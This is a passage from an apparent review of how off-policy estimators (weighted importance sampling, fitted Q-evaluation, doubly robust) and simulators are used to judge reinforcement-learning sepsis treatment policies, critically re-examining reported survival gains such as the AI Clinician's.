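With WIS, replacing the neural network with nearest neighbours cut the squared error by 39% in the random split and 56% in the vasopressor split. These reductions are better evidence for nearest neighbours than the distances by SOFA band, because group 1's average return does not depend on how similarity between patients is defined.

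The doubly robust results barely depend on the model of the clinicians. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the fitted value model dominating the estimate. That fits the vasopressor split, where the value model alone has an error of 3.87 and the combined estimate 3.90. It fits the random split less well, because there the value model alone was nearly right and adding the weighted correction raised the squared error more than tenfold, from 0.177 to about 2. The correction is meant to remove the value model's bias, but here there was little to remove, so it mostly added noise. Oddly, the noise was the same with both models of the clinicians, though with ten pairs of groups this may be a coincidence.

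### What the errors mean in returns

An error of 1.6 is hard to interpret without the reward scale, which Raghu and colleagues do not state in this study. They describe a final reward based on whether the patient survives and smaller rewards for improvement along the way. Their model-based study from the same year uses the same kind of reward and the same stacked state, with a final reward of plus or minus 15.

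The size of the errors also suggests final rewards of plus or minus 15. If survival earned 1 and death −1, a typical error of 2.2 would exceed the difference of 2 between everyone living and everyone dying. If the final rewards were plus or minus 100, then at 13% mortality even a plain average of 200 patients' final rewards would have a mean squared error of about 23. With plus or minus 15, the mean squared error would be about 0.5, which is low enough to be consistent with the errors in the table.

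The figure of 0.5 is also a useful benchmark for the random split. Since the two groups' doctors followed the same policy, averaging the returns of 200 patients from group 2 without weights would give an error of about 0.7. Weighting more than doubled that error. With nearest neighbours, the WIS estimate was about as noisy as a plain average over 40 of the 200 patients, and with the neural network, over 25. The extra noise came from small chance differences between two estimates of the same policy, multiplied over a whole stay.

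### What passing the check would prove

A random split cannot reveal a hidden confounder such as skin temperature, which doctors may act on but the chart omits. Doctors in both halves respond to it the same way, so the weights stay near 1 and the estimate is about right. But the confounder could badly bias the estimate for a policy that ignores skin temperature.

In the vasopressor split, patients who never received a vasopressor mostly never needed one, so groups 1 and 2 differ in health as well as treatment. Group 1's average return may therefore be the wrong target.

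In an invented example of 1,000 patients, 700 never get a vasopressor and 5% of them die, while 300 get one and 32% die. Group 1 is 350 of the untreated patients, whose final rewards average 13.5. Group 2 is the other 350 untreated patients and the 300 treated ones, with 17.5% mortality and an average reward of 9.8. If vasopressors made no difference to anyone's survival, group 1's policy of never giving them would be worth 9.8 for group 2. But the check compares the estimate with group 1's 13.5, so a correct estimate would count as an error of 3.7.

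WIS would probably do well in this example because of a bias. Group 1's policy gives no vasopressors, so nearly all the weight in group 2 falls on its 350 untreated patients, who resemble group 1. The estimate comes out near 13.5, which looks perfect but is far too high for group 2 as a whole. Gottesman and colleagues found the same bias when a policy of never treating anyone had the best estimated value.

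*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives this bias as a reason for leaving out off-policy estimates altogether.

The real results resemble the invented ones. In the vasopressor split, WIS with nearest neighbours had the smallest error, while the fitted model alone had an error of nearly 2 points. The model's estimates hardly varied in the random split, so most of its error in the vasopressor split is probably a steady offset that more patients would not reduce. Raghu and colleagues do not report the direction of this offset. If the model's estimate for group 1's policy was below group 1's own average, it may have been closer to the truth for group 2 than the target was. A fairer test would divide patients by something that affects treatment but not illness, such as which doctor was on duty.

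Neither split is as far from current practice as a learned policy is. The distance between a policy that always gives one dose and the clinicians' policy is 1 minus the probability that clinicians give that dose. If they give it 40% of the time, the distance is 0.6, twice that of the vasopressor split. Softening the policy as Sun and Tang do reduces this only to 0.54. WIS gets noisier as the distance grows. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis doses with a generative model of patients, includes WIS estimates mainly to allow comparison with earlier work.

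### The errors beside the claimed gains

Raghu and colleagues' 2017 continuous-state paper used only final rewards of plus or minus 15, so its scale is close to that of the split check. Their best learned policy gained 0.86 over the physicians, which they translated into 2.7 fewer deaths per 100 patients. At that rate, an error of 1.6 in the return corresponds to about 5 deaths per 100.

The typical errors in the split check, 1.4 to 2.2 for estimators that use weights, are therefore about twice the gain. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Raghu and colleagues drew only 200 patients at a time for the check but had 3,580 test patients in 2017. If the error of 1.6 were entirely due to chance, it would shrink to about 0.4 with 3,580 patients.

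But that smaller figure applies to two nearly identical policies. Far fewer patients have any weight under a learned policy. If only 25 counted, as in Gottesman and colleagues' test, the standard error of the average final reward would be about 2.0, assuming 13% mortality. An offset like the fitted model's would not shrink. Raghu and colleagues also say in their methods that they used the training set for the estimate, but in their results they say they used the test set. Using the training set would favour the learned policy.

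### Does the method get the clinicians right?

An easier check, which doesn't require splitting the data, is to use an estimator to value the clinicians' policy and compare the result with the clinicians' average return in the records. Raghu and colleagues did this in their model-based study, where the logged average was 9.90. They learned a policy with PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and then blended it with the clinicians' policy according to the patient's SOFA score. The last column comes from a fitted value model with no weights.

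| Low SOFA | Medium SOFA | High SOFA | WIS | Weighted doubly robust | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned | learned | learned | 10.8 | 11.5 | 9.33 |
| learned | learned | clinicians | 11.7 | 11.8 | 9.35 |
| clinicians | learned | clinicians | 12.1 | 12.8 | 9.35 |
| learned | clinicians | learned | 7.63 | 7.58 | 9.34 |
| clinicians | clinicians | clinicians | 10.2 | 9.87 | 9.36 |

WIS overestimated the clinicians' logged average return by 0.3, the doubly robust estimate was almost exact, and the fitted model underestimated it by 0.54. The best blend's estimated return was higher than the logged average by 2.2 with WIS and 2.9 with the doubly robust estimator, several times the size of those errors. Raghu and colleagues concluded that the blend might improve on current care.

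The clinicians' row is a much easier test than the others, though. If the same model of the clinicians were used in both the numerator and the denominator of every ratio, all the weights would be 1 and WIS would automatically return the logged average. The gap of 0.3 probably arose because Raghu and colleagues modelled the clinicians twice, with a neural network as the starting point for PPO and with 250 nearest neighbours for the weights. It may also reflect a difference between the test patients and the whole dataset. Either way, the row shows how well the estimators work when hardly any correction is needed.

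The fitted model rates all five policies within 0.03 of one another, and Raghu and colleagues note that it does not distinguish between them. This could mean that the doses hardly matter or that the model's predictions hardly depend on them. The doubly robust estimate of 12.8 is the sum of a model value of about 9.35 and a correction of about 3.4 from the weights. The whole gain therefore comes from the weights, for which Raghu and colleagues do not report an effective sample size.

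The WIS estimates also appear to be noisy. Replacing the clinicians with the learned policy for patients with low and high scores lowers the estimate by 1.3 points when the learned policy treats the medium group (12.1 to 10.8), but by 2.6 points when the clinicians treat that group (10.2 to 7.63). The true effect could differ because patients move between groups, but errors of about a point would produce the same pattern. With such errors, picking the blend with the highest estimate favours blends whose estimates the errors raised.

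### Predicted and observed deaths

The 2017 study seems to pass a similar check using mortality, a measure doctors understand. It used a curve relating return to mortality to estimate a 13.9% death rate under the physicians' treatment, and 13.7% of the test patients died.

The curve falls as the return rises, as it should, except at low returns, where there were few examples. But Raghu and colleagues made it from the same 3,580 patients on whom they checked it, and a curve fitted to a group's deaths will tend to reproduce that group's death rate. The small difference could arise because the curve counts time windows instead of patients, and patients who died spent slightly longer in intensive care than survivors (58.8 hours against 57.6 across the cohort). That alone would turn 13.7% into 13.9%. Raghu and colleagues could have tested the curve properly by building it from half the patients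 and applying it to the rest.

*DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, uses a later version of the method. It estimates returns with a doubly robust estimator and relates them to deaths and laboratory results under the clinicians' care. It uses the returns to rank policies, not to predict mortality directly, which is a more modest use of such a curve.

### One group of clinicians, two values

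Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, trained a Q-learning policy on 18,830 MIMIC-III patients and evaluated it on held-out patients with three estimators. Their estimates for the clinicians differ from each other.

| Policy | WIS | Fitted Q-evaluation | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 8.60 | 17.76 | 17.50 |
| Learned policy | 9.18 | 18.42 | 17.80 |
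| Gain | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The columns should be comparable, because all three estimators estimate the average discounted return and Purwanti and colleagues describe only one reward and one discount factor. The reward is plus or minus 15 for survival or death, with smaller terms for changes in SOFA and lactate, and the discount factor is 0.97 per four-hour window. Yet the fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimate for the clinicians is more than twice the WIS estimate, and the difference of 9.2 is about 14 times the largest gain.

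The higher figure is hard to believe. Of the patients in the cohort, 26.4% died, so the final rewards average 7.1 before discounting. Discounting over stays that averaged about 19 windows reduces this to about 4.0. For FQE to be right, the smaller rewards would have to add nearly 14 points per patient, more than three times the contribution of survival and death. In Raghu and colleagues' model-based study, which used a similar formula, the smaller rewards seemed to add very little. Even for 8.60 to be right, they would have to add more than 4 points. Purwanti and colleagues give neither the weights of the smaller rewards nor the clinicians' logged average, which would have settled the question.

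The doubly robust estimate is close to FQE's, presumably because the fitted model supplies most of it, as in the vasopressor split. All three estimates favor the learned policy, and Purwanti and colleagues argue that this agreement supports their finding. But an estimator that is 9 points off for the clinicians could easily be 0.66 off for the difference between two policies. Some shared error will cancel in the subtraction, but nobody knows how much.

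Their dose categories suggest there may also have been an earlier processing error. The top fluid category starts at 6,010 mL in four hours, and because the categories are quartiles, a quarter of all windows with any fluid would have exceeded that. The corresponding cutoff in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* was 856 mL, so the larger numbers look like running totals.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) were more careful about the probabilities in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Their policy samples doses from a language model trained to imitate clinicians, then uses a separate value model to choose among them. They restrict the language model's output to the 25 dose combinations so they can calculate the exact probability of each one for the importance weights. On held-out MIMIC-III patients, the policy's doubly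 robust value was 0.214 above the clinicians' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), and FQE also estimated a higher value for the policy.

That gives exact probabilities only for the evaluation policy, so the clinicians' probabilities still have to be estimated. The clinicians' value in the comparison is an estimate too. Pei and colleagues also acknowledge that drawing candidate doses from a model of clinicians does not guarantee enough logged examples of every dose the policy selects. However, they had to cap fewer importance ratios with this approach than for a policy that always chose the dose the value model rated highest.

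## What do tests in simulated patients show?

The split-sample check could test the estimators only on policies that doctors had followed. Simulated patients are sets of numbers that a program updates after each treatment, so researchers can test any policy on them. They let an artificial clinician treat the patients and use only the records of that treatment to estimate a new policy's value. Then they run the new policy in the simulator to find its true value and measure the estimate's error.

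### Four vital signs and three treatments

Oberst and Sontag (2019) wrote a small sepsis simulator for *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Others have reused it, including Tang and colleagues in their test of factored actions. The simulator represents a patient by heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and glucose, each with a few levels such as low, normal and high. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. At each step the clinician gives or withholds each of three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation), so there are eight possible actions.

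A patient dies when at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, which gives a reward of −1. A patient goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped, which gives a reward of +1. If neither happens within 20 steps, the return is zero. The simulator has no fluids or dose levels, so it cannot show whether a recommended dose is right. It is useful because its rules and the value of every policy are known exactly.

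Oberst and Sontag used a sepsis simulator to show how badly the estimators can fail. Their artificial clinician knew the simulator's rules and could see every patient variable, including diabetes, so it treated patients almost perfectly except for a random action 5% of the time. They recorded 1,000 patients, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a policy from the remaining data. The learned policy scored higher than the clinician under both weighted importance sampling (WIS) and a fitted model, but it did much worse than the clinician on 1,000 new simulated patients.

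Suppose 100 patients have normal heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, but 10 of them have dangerously low glucose. The clinician keeps treating those 10 and stops treatment for the other 90, who go home. If glucose is deleted from the records, all 100 patients look the same, and every patient whose treatment stopped went home. The program learns to stop treatment for all 100, and the estimators rate this policy highly because they use the same records.

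To find the error without running the policy, Oberst and Sontag replayed each recorded patient under the learned policy. The replay keeps the random draws that would explain the patient's recorded course and changes only the treatments. For 10% of the patients, the replay turned a recorded death into a likely survival. A reader of such patients' full charts can see that the policy stops treatment while glucose is dangerously low. The replays were as optimistic as the fitted model they were based on, so they were useful only for choosing which charts to read.

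### Which estimator picks the best policy?

Tang and Wiens used the same simulator to compare estimators. They generated 10,000 patients for learning and another 10,000 for evaluation, all given randomly chosen treatments. They learned 96 candidate policies by varying a neural network's size, learning rate and training time. They ranked the candidates with each estimator and compared the rankings with the true order, which they calculated from the simulator's rules. They repeated all of this ten times.

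The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with the truth | How the estimates behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) | 0.89 | closest to the true values |
| WIS | 0.74 | scattered over almost the whole range from −1 to 1 |
| Fitted model of patients | 0.66 | near 0 for almost every policy |
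| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 | sometimes chose a policy more than 0.5 worse than the best |
| The learning algorithm's own Q-values | below 0.3 | poor guide to the best policy |

The last row is strong evidence against comparing policies by their own Q-values, as the first sepsis studies did. The doubly robust result is more surprising, because that estimator combines the two estimators that ranked policies best, yet it did worse than either. If every patient either dies or goes home, a loss of 0.5 means 25 more deaths per 100 patients.

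The five policies that each estimator ranked highest nearly always included one about as good as the best candidate. This helps researchers who can try out five policies, but a hospital has to choose one without trying any. Using WIS to cut the field to 24 candidates before applying FQE worked as well as FQE alone, except with only 500 evaluation patients, where it did worse, probably because WIS had discarded good candidates.

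This 2021 study is an early result, and its conditions suited FQE. Treatment was random, so every action appeared often, the state was complete, and no measurements were missing. When Tang and Wiens replaced the random clinician with a nearly optimal one, the chosen policies were slightly worse. They also aimed to measure only how well estimators rank policies, and an estimator can rank policies perfectly but still overstate the number of lives each would save.

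Later work supports FQE only under certain conditions. *OPERA* (2024), which combines several estimators into one, uses the same simulator with just 200 or 1,000 patients and includes a version with hidden variables. FQE became significantly more accurate with cross-fitting, which fits the model on some patients and calculates the value on others. In the resampling trial, FQE also overestimated the value of policies when the data were grouped into wide time windows. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) tested learning algorithms on this simulator and three for other illnesses, with added noise, missing data and differences in how patients respond to drugs. Common algorithms performed inconsistently, so the method that works best in one simulated setting may not work best in another.

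### A simulator made from MIMIC-III

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the *ICU-Sepsis* simulator from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, following the AI Clinician's method. For every state and dose, they counted which states patients moved to next and turned the counts into probabilities. The simulator has 713 patient states and three more that mark survival, death and the end of the episode. A policy earns 1 if the patient survives to 90 days and 0 if the patient dies, with no discounting, so its value is the share of simulated patients who survive.

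Counts are unreliable for rare doses, so Choudhary and colleagues used a dose's own counts only if doctors gave it more than 20 times in a given state. They built a second simulator with the AI Clinician's threshold of 5 to see what difference the threshold makes.

| | Real records | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, clinicians' policy | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Survival, random doses | – | 78% | 74% |
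| Survival, best possible policy | – | 88% | 96% |
| Average windows per stay, clinicians' policy | 13.3 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Average windows per stay, best possible policy | – | 11.0 | 24.8 |

Lowering the threshold raises the best possible survival by 8 percentage points without adding any medical knowledge. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the policy exploits rare doses that happened to precede good outcomes. A simple calculation supports this. If 77% of patients live whatever the dose, six patients in a row will all live 21% of the time, but 21 in a row will do so only 0.4% of the time. With hundreds of states and 25 doses in each, a threshold of 5 allows many doses that look good only by chance, and the best policy chooses them. Results also varied more in the simulator with the lower threshold when the researchers removed allowed doses at random.

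Random doses do as well as the clinicians' doses because, when a policy picks a rare dose, the simulator uses the average result of the common doses in that state. A random policy therefore amounts to choosing at random among treatments that doctors often gave.

Under the clinicians' policy, simulated stays are about four windows shorter than real ones. A table built from all the counts would reproduce the average stay exactly, since the same counts supply both the doses and the next states. The difference probably comes from the states and doses that the threshold removed. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use ICU-Sepsis to guide treatment. They built it to compare learning algorithms, and it is a hard test. Ordinary Q-learning, free to experiment, needed about 286,000 simulated patients to settle at 84% survival.

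### Filling in 15,587 missing answers

ICU-Sepsis has 713 × 25 = 17,825 combinations of state and dose. Of these, 2,238 (13%) pass the threshold, or about three supported doses per state. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examined how much the results depend on the invented outcomes for the other 15,587.

By default, the simulator averages the supported doses, which Alif and colleagues call the mean rule. Its software also offers a terminate rule, under which any unsupported dose kills the simulated patient. Choudhary and colleagues prefer the mean rule because, with artificial deaths, the results would mostly reflect how quickly an algorithm learns to avoid unsupported doses.

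A policy that picks doses at random has a value of 0.780 under the mean rule and 0.008 under the terminate rule. The clinicians' policy drops from 0.782 to 0.416, because doctors gave unsupported doses in about 12% of windows. The value of 0.416 cannot describe real care, since 77% of the real patients lived, counting those who got the rare doses. But the simulator keeps no record of what happened after a rare dose, so it can't be used to show that 0.416 is wrong.

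Alif and colleagues therefore use the two rules as limits instead of choosing between them. If V is the share of simulated patients who survive under a policy, then

V(terminate rule) ≤ true V ≤ V(mean rule).

The first inequality holds if the supported part of the simulator is right, because two versions of the simulator with the same supported rows can differ only in what happens after an unsupported dose, and no outcome is worse than death. The second inequality needs an assumption that Alif and colleagues call "no hidden benefit". It states that giving an unsupported dose once, and then continuing with the policy, is on average no better than giving one of the supported doses.

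Suppose policy B gives an unsupported dose to 10% of patients, and 80% of the others survive. Under the terminate rule, B's value is 0.9 × 80% = 72%. If supported doses would also have saved 80% of the remaining 10%, the mean rule gives B a value of 80%. B's highest possible value is 82%, if every patient who gets an unsupported dose survives. Policy A gives only supported doses and saves 81%. It therefore does better than B if unsupported doses work no better than supported ones, but worse if they save everyone who gets them.

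Alif and colleagues call a comparison certified when the lower limit of one policy is above the upper limit of the other:

V(A, terminate rule) > V(B, mean rule).

The assumption is needed only for the losing policy, B. It becomes unnecessary if the right-hand side is replaced with B's value under the terminate rule plus the probability that B ever gives an unsupported dose, which is 72% + 10% = 82% in the example.

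The assumption is plausible where doctors avoid a dose because they know it is harmful. But a learned policy is interesting mainly because it might find a good treatment that doctors overlook, and the assumption rules that out for the losing policy. No one can check the assumption from the records, so Alif and colleagues also calculate how much hidden benefit would overturn each certified claim.

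### What survives on ICU-Sepsis

The table gives the limits for five policies. "Restricted" batch-constrained Q-learning may choose only supported doses, and the unrestricted version may choose any.

| Policy | Stays with an unsupported dose | Lower limit | Upper limit, no hidden benefit | Upper limit, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible with supported doses | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
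| Batch-constrained Q-learning, restricted | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, unrestricted | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random doses | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

By the mean rule alone, unrestricted batch-constrained Q-learning came third of the 19 policies, but by its limits, it doesn't beat any of the others. Without the assumption, no policy certainly beats the clinicians, or even random doses, because 0.875 is below both 0.892 and 0.997.

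In a larger comparison, Alif and colleagues trained 20 learning methods on each of 50 sets of simulated records, which gave 50 policies per set. They could certify 72.9% of all pairs of policies. In almost all of these pairs, neither policy ever gives an unsupported dose, so the filling rule makes no difference. Among the pairs where the rule could matter, they certified 46.3% with the assumption and 6.6% without it.

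Most of the claims that depend on the assumption are also fragile. Half of them fail if the hidden benefit is 9% of its largest possible size. For unrestricted batch-constrained Q-learning, 10% of that size is 0.4 percentage points of survival, far less than any trial could detect.

A ranking on ICU-Sepsis is also weak evidence about whether avoiding rare doses is wise. Under both rules, the best policy limited to supported doses does as well as any other policy, so the restriction doesn't worsen the best achievable outcome in the simulator, though it could for real patients.

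### Are the certified comparisons right?

Nobody knows the true outcomes behind ICU-Sepsis, so Alif and colleagues tested their method on Oberst and Sontag's simulator. They generated 2,000 or 10,000 hospital stays with an artificial physician and applied the ICU-Sepsis procedure to the records, with thresholds of 5 and 20. They then compared the certified claims with the true ranking of the policies.

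In the first test, the method received the true probabilities for every supported dose and certified 152,237 comparisons, all correctly. Of these, 110,330 did not need the assumption and could not have been wrong, so only the 41,907 that relied on it tested the method. In most states the physician's records supported only one dose, which suits the method, but the method also made no errors when the physician was made less consistent.

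The assumption seems to hold in that simulator because doses that a nearly perfect physician avoids are mostly harmful. Alif and colleagues also built artificial decision problems in which avoided actions had hidden benefits. There, 2,342 of the 3,459 claims that needed the assumption were wrong. Calculating how much hidden benefit would overturn each claim flagged most of the wrong ones. Among claims that could withstand more than half of the largest possible benefit, only 3% were wrong.

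A real benchmark has to estimate its probabilities from patient data. When Alif and colleagues did this on the sepsis simulator, 10.6% of the certified claims were wrong. Ranking policies by the terminate rule alone, and claiming the same number of pairs, gave a similar error rate, 9.0%. Most of the wrong claims compared two policies that use only supported doses, for which the limits coincide and the method does not guard against errors. In the setting with 2,000 stays and a threshold of 5, 89 certified claims ranked one of five learning methods above a sixth, but the sixth was actually better in all 89.

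When the limits were widened to allow for this uncertainty, by resampling the hospital stays, wrong claims fell to 2.4%, but only about half of the pairs were still certified. Limits with a strict statistical guarantee spanned at least 94% of the possible range and certified no pairs. MIMIC-III has about 17,000 sepsis patients, not many more than the 10,000 in the larger of these tests, and they are spread across far more states and doses.

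Hidden confounders cause more errors. When the physician could see diabetes but the benchmark could not, 43.7% of certified claims were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the benchmark saw everything. When glucose was also hidden from the benchmark, only 9.8% were wrong, probably because the policies then differed more in true value and were harder to misrank. Alif and colleagues recommend publishing both limits for every policy and assessing errors from estimation separately from errors due to the choice of state.

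### Simulators that learn their patients

Newer simulators replace the table of counts with a neural network. Wang and colleagues built MedGym in 2026 to remove the fixed time step. They start from an equation for how a patient's physiology changes, add a neural network that corrects it, and train a second network to predict the patient's condition after any length of time. A policy can therefore choose when to treat as well as what to give. The sepsis version has six physiological variables and three continuous treatments. They found that the timing of treatment and how closely a policy is tailored to the patient both affect performance.

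The simulator fits a separate model to each MIMIC-III patient, using only that patient's record. If a patient never received a vasopressor, her record doesn't show how she would respond to one. Her model has to take that response from the general equation or the network's prediction, so a test of any policy that gives her the drug relies on an assumed response.

*EHR-MPC* uses a network like those in language models, trained on records from eight hospitals that are written as sequences of codes for measurements, drugs and the passing of time. To simulate a treatment, a program inserts its code into a patient's sequence and the network continues the record. The program compares the simulated courses under several treatments, recommends the first step of the best one, and repeats the process when new measurements arrive. This planner performed about as well as reinforcement learning policies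 when evaluated by importance sampling, and better in simulation. The simulation result deserves little weight because the planner chooses treatments using the same kind of model that scores them.

Running a policy in a simulator fitted to records is another way of calculating the model-based estimate described earlier, and it has the same bias from hidden confounders such as skin temperature. Simulating a million patients instead of a thousand narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce this bias.

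A simulator can make accurate predictions for held-out patients and still be wrong about what would happen under a policy's care, because the same doctors treated those patients for the same unrecorded reasons. A simulator fitted to four-hour averages also reproduces any distortions from the averaging. Records from eight hospitals should contain more examples of doses that are rare in any one of them, especially where local habits differ, but confounding by skin temperature would remain if doctors in all eight respond to it.

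## Have the reported survival gains held up?

In the simulators, an estimator could rate a learned policy above the clinician even when the policy was much worse. A policy's true performance on real patients is unknown, so readers have to judge a reported gain by whether it holds up when other researchers re-analyse it. The main gains have held up poorly. The methods behind them also rate random doses and no treatment highly, and the results change with the reward, the estimator and the hospital. No re-analysis has shown that the policies would harm patients.

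### Two claims from the same records

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues claimed that their continuous-state policies could cut hospital mortality by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 13.7%. That range matches only their best policy, which was learned from the autoencoder's vector. They put mortality at 11.2% ± 0.4 under that policy and 13.9% ± 0.5 under the physicians, so the gap ranges from 13.4 − 11.6 = 1.8 points to 14.4 − 10.8 = 3.6 points. They put mortality under their other policy, which used the raw measurements, at 12.8%, only 1.1 points below the physicians.

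The margins of error are too narrow. If a hospital had treated all 3,580 test patients under a policy and 11.2% had died, the standard error from chance alone would be about 0.5 percentage points. A margin of 0.4 points for a policy that nobody has followed must leave out most of the uncertainty, including all the uncertainty from the importance weights.

Raghu and colleagues also argued that the policies made clinical sense. Like the physicians, the best policy gave vasopressors sparingly, and its moderate fluid doses were consistent with a large study that had linked high first-day volumes to death. They added that patients died least often when they received the dose the policy recommended. For fluids, this was true of the policy with the smaller estimated gain, but for the policy with the lowest estimated mortality, deaths fell as the difference between the given and recommended doses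 grew.

The AI Clinician followed a year later with a much larger test. Komorowski and colleagues learned their policies from 80% of 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions and used the other 20% to choose among 500 models. They tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions in eRI, an American intensive-care database run with Philips Healthcare. With weighted importance sampling (WIS), the median value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to 100. In MIMIC-III, once they had built enough models, the lower 95% confidence limit for the best AI policy was above the upper limit for the highest-valued clinicians' policy.

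Komorowski and colleagues based their case on the independent database, a rule that limited the policy to doses clinicians gave fairly often, and the lower mortality of patients whose doses matched the policy's advice. The policy recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. This agreed with the view of doctors who favour early, low-dose vasopressors to avoid excess fluid. Komorowski and colleagues did not convert the policy's estimated value into a number of lives saved, and they called for clinical trials.

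Converting the returns to mortality shows that the AI policy's estimated value of 84.5 cannot be right. Hospital mortality in eRI was 16.4%, so without discounting the clinicians' average return would be 67.2. Their estimated value of 56.9 is 15% lower, presumably because of discounting. If discounting lowers the AI policy's return by the same proportion, a policy under which every patient survived would have a value of about 85. Even without discounting, a value of 84.5 means a mortality of 7.8%, less than half the actual rate.

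The two studies' recommendations also conflict. Raghu and colleagues concluded that vasopressors may not be a good first response to sepsis, while the AI Clinician's main recommendation was to use them more. Both studies used MIMIC-III to train their policies, and Komorowski and Celi worked on both. A later study, *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that learned policies tend to avoid aggressive treatment because sicker patients receive more of it and die more often.

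Peake and colleagues' trial of early vasopressors comes closest to testing the general direction of the AI Clinician's recommendations, and it found no benefit on the main outcome. The trial compared two broad strategies in emergency patients, so it does not rule out a benefit from tailoring doses to each patient, but it makes a large gain from this shift in treatment hard to believe.

### Why random doses produce the same U

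Both studies plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Such plots tend to be U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero, and both groups took this as support for their policies. Gottesman and colleagues made the same plot for their own learned policy, a policy that picked doses at random and a policy that never treated anyone. All three plots had the same shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

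Confounding explains the plot for the policy that never treats. Its recommended dose is always zero, so the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given is the dose the patient got. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap even if the drug does nothing.

The other two policies look similar because the typical doses in the lower quartile categories are all close to zero on the scale of the plot. The table illustrates this with invented death rates and fluid doses, chosen to fit the quartile cuts given earlier.

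| Fluid given in 4 hours | Patients who die | Gap if the policy recommends none | Gap if it recommends 40 mL | Gap if it recommends 170 mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mL | 8% | 40 | 0 | −130 |
| 170 mL | 10% | 170 | 130 | 0 |
| 520 mL | 14% | 520 | 480 | 350 |
| 1,200 mL | 30% | 1,200 | 1,160 | 1,030 |

The patients who got 1,200 mL have the highest mortality, and they end up far from zero whichever of these doses the policy recommends. Only a recommendation in the top category can bring them close to zero. If a policy recommends the top category mostly for very sick patients, those whose doctors gave less will form the other arm of the U, also with high mortality.

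The low mortality of patients whose vasopressor doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations is weak evidence for the policy's doses. In eRI, patients received a dose very close to the recommended one 58% of the time. But they received vasopressors only 17% of the time, and the policy recommended them 30% of the time, so in at least 53% of windows patients received none and the policy recommended none. These windows make up at least nine-tenths of the matches, and most of the patients in them were presumably not in shock.

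Komorowski and colleagues later acknowledged another problem. They had averaged each patient's gap between given and recommended doses over the whole stay, so a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. The results changed when they added up the absolute differences instead.

Gottesman and colleagues suggest that equal-width dose categories might avoid the effect, but nearly all windows would then fall into the lowest few, leaving very little data on the sickest patients. They recommend avoiding such plots and asking clinicians to judge whether a policy makes sense.

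### The policy that treats nobody

The AI Clinician paper also included values for a policy that never gives either drug. Jeter and colleagues noticed that this policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They took this as a sign that either the model or the evaluation method was flawed.

One group could not get the original code at the time, so they rebuilt the system from its published description. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, of whom 40% died. Their best policy had a value of about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the clinicians, and they translated the policy's value into a mortality of roughly 30%. Their version also produced an impressive gain. But in the one patient whose course they plotted, it recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period when arterial pressure was below the target of 65 mm Hg.

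Jeter and colleagues attributed the reported survival gains to importance sampling. Some patients die despite the best care. Those deaths lower the clinicians' score, but they lower the learned policy's score only if it would have given the same doses. A policy can therefore score better by choosing different doses from the clinicians in difficult cases.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the rebuilt system used a different model and different patients. They pointed out that a cohort in which everyone got both drugs leaves out one of the hardest decisions, when to start. They also objected to drawing conclusions from one patient, whose real doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours for unknown reasons. These objections are fair, and the rebuilt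 system is weak evidence of the doses the AI Clinician would recommend.

Their answer on the no-treatment policy is weaker. They agreed that WIS estimates this policy's value from only the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias affects the AI policy, arguing that it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give and that the clinicians' policy, though closer to no treatment, has the lowest value of the three.

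But the bias depends on which patients keep their weight in the estimate, not on how much treatment the policy recommends. Of the three values, only the clinicians' uses every patient. The AI policy's value comes mainly from patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations. Neither the main paper nor the reply gives the effective sample size, which was only 25 in a similar test by Gottesman and colleagues.

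As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of their 750 states, doctors had given the recommended dose more than 5% of the time. That is a low threshold for evaluation. If a policy always gives a dose that doctors chose 5% of the time, each matching decision multiplies a patient's weight in the estimate by 20, and three in a row multiply it by 8,000. In the remaining 237 states, almost a third, doctors had given the recommended dose 5% of the time or less.

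They also simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 windows, against 14.42. This shows that they built the transition table correctly, but it is not evidence about a policy that gives other doses.

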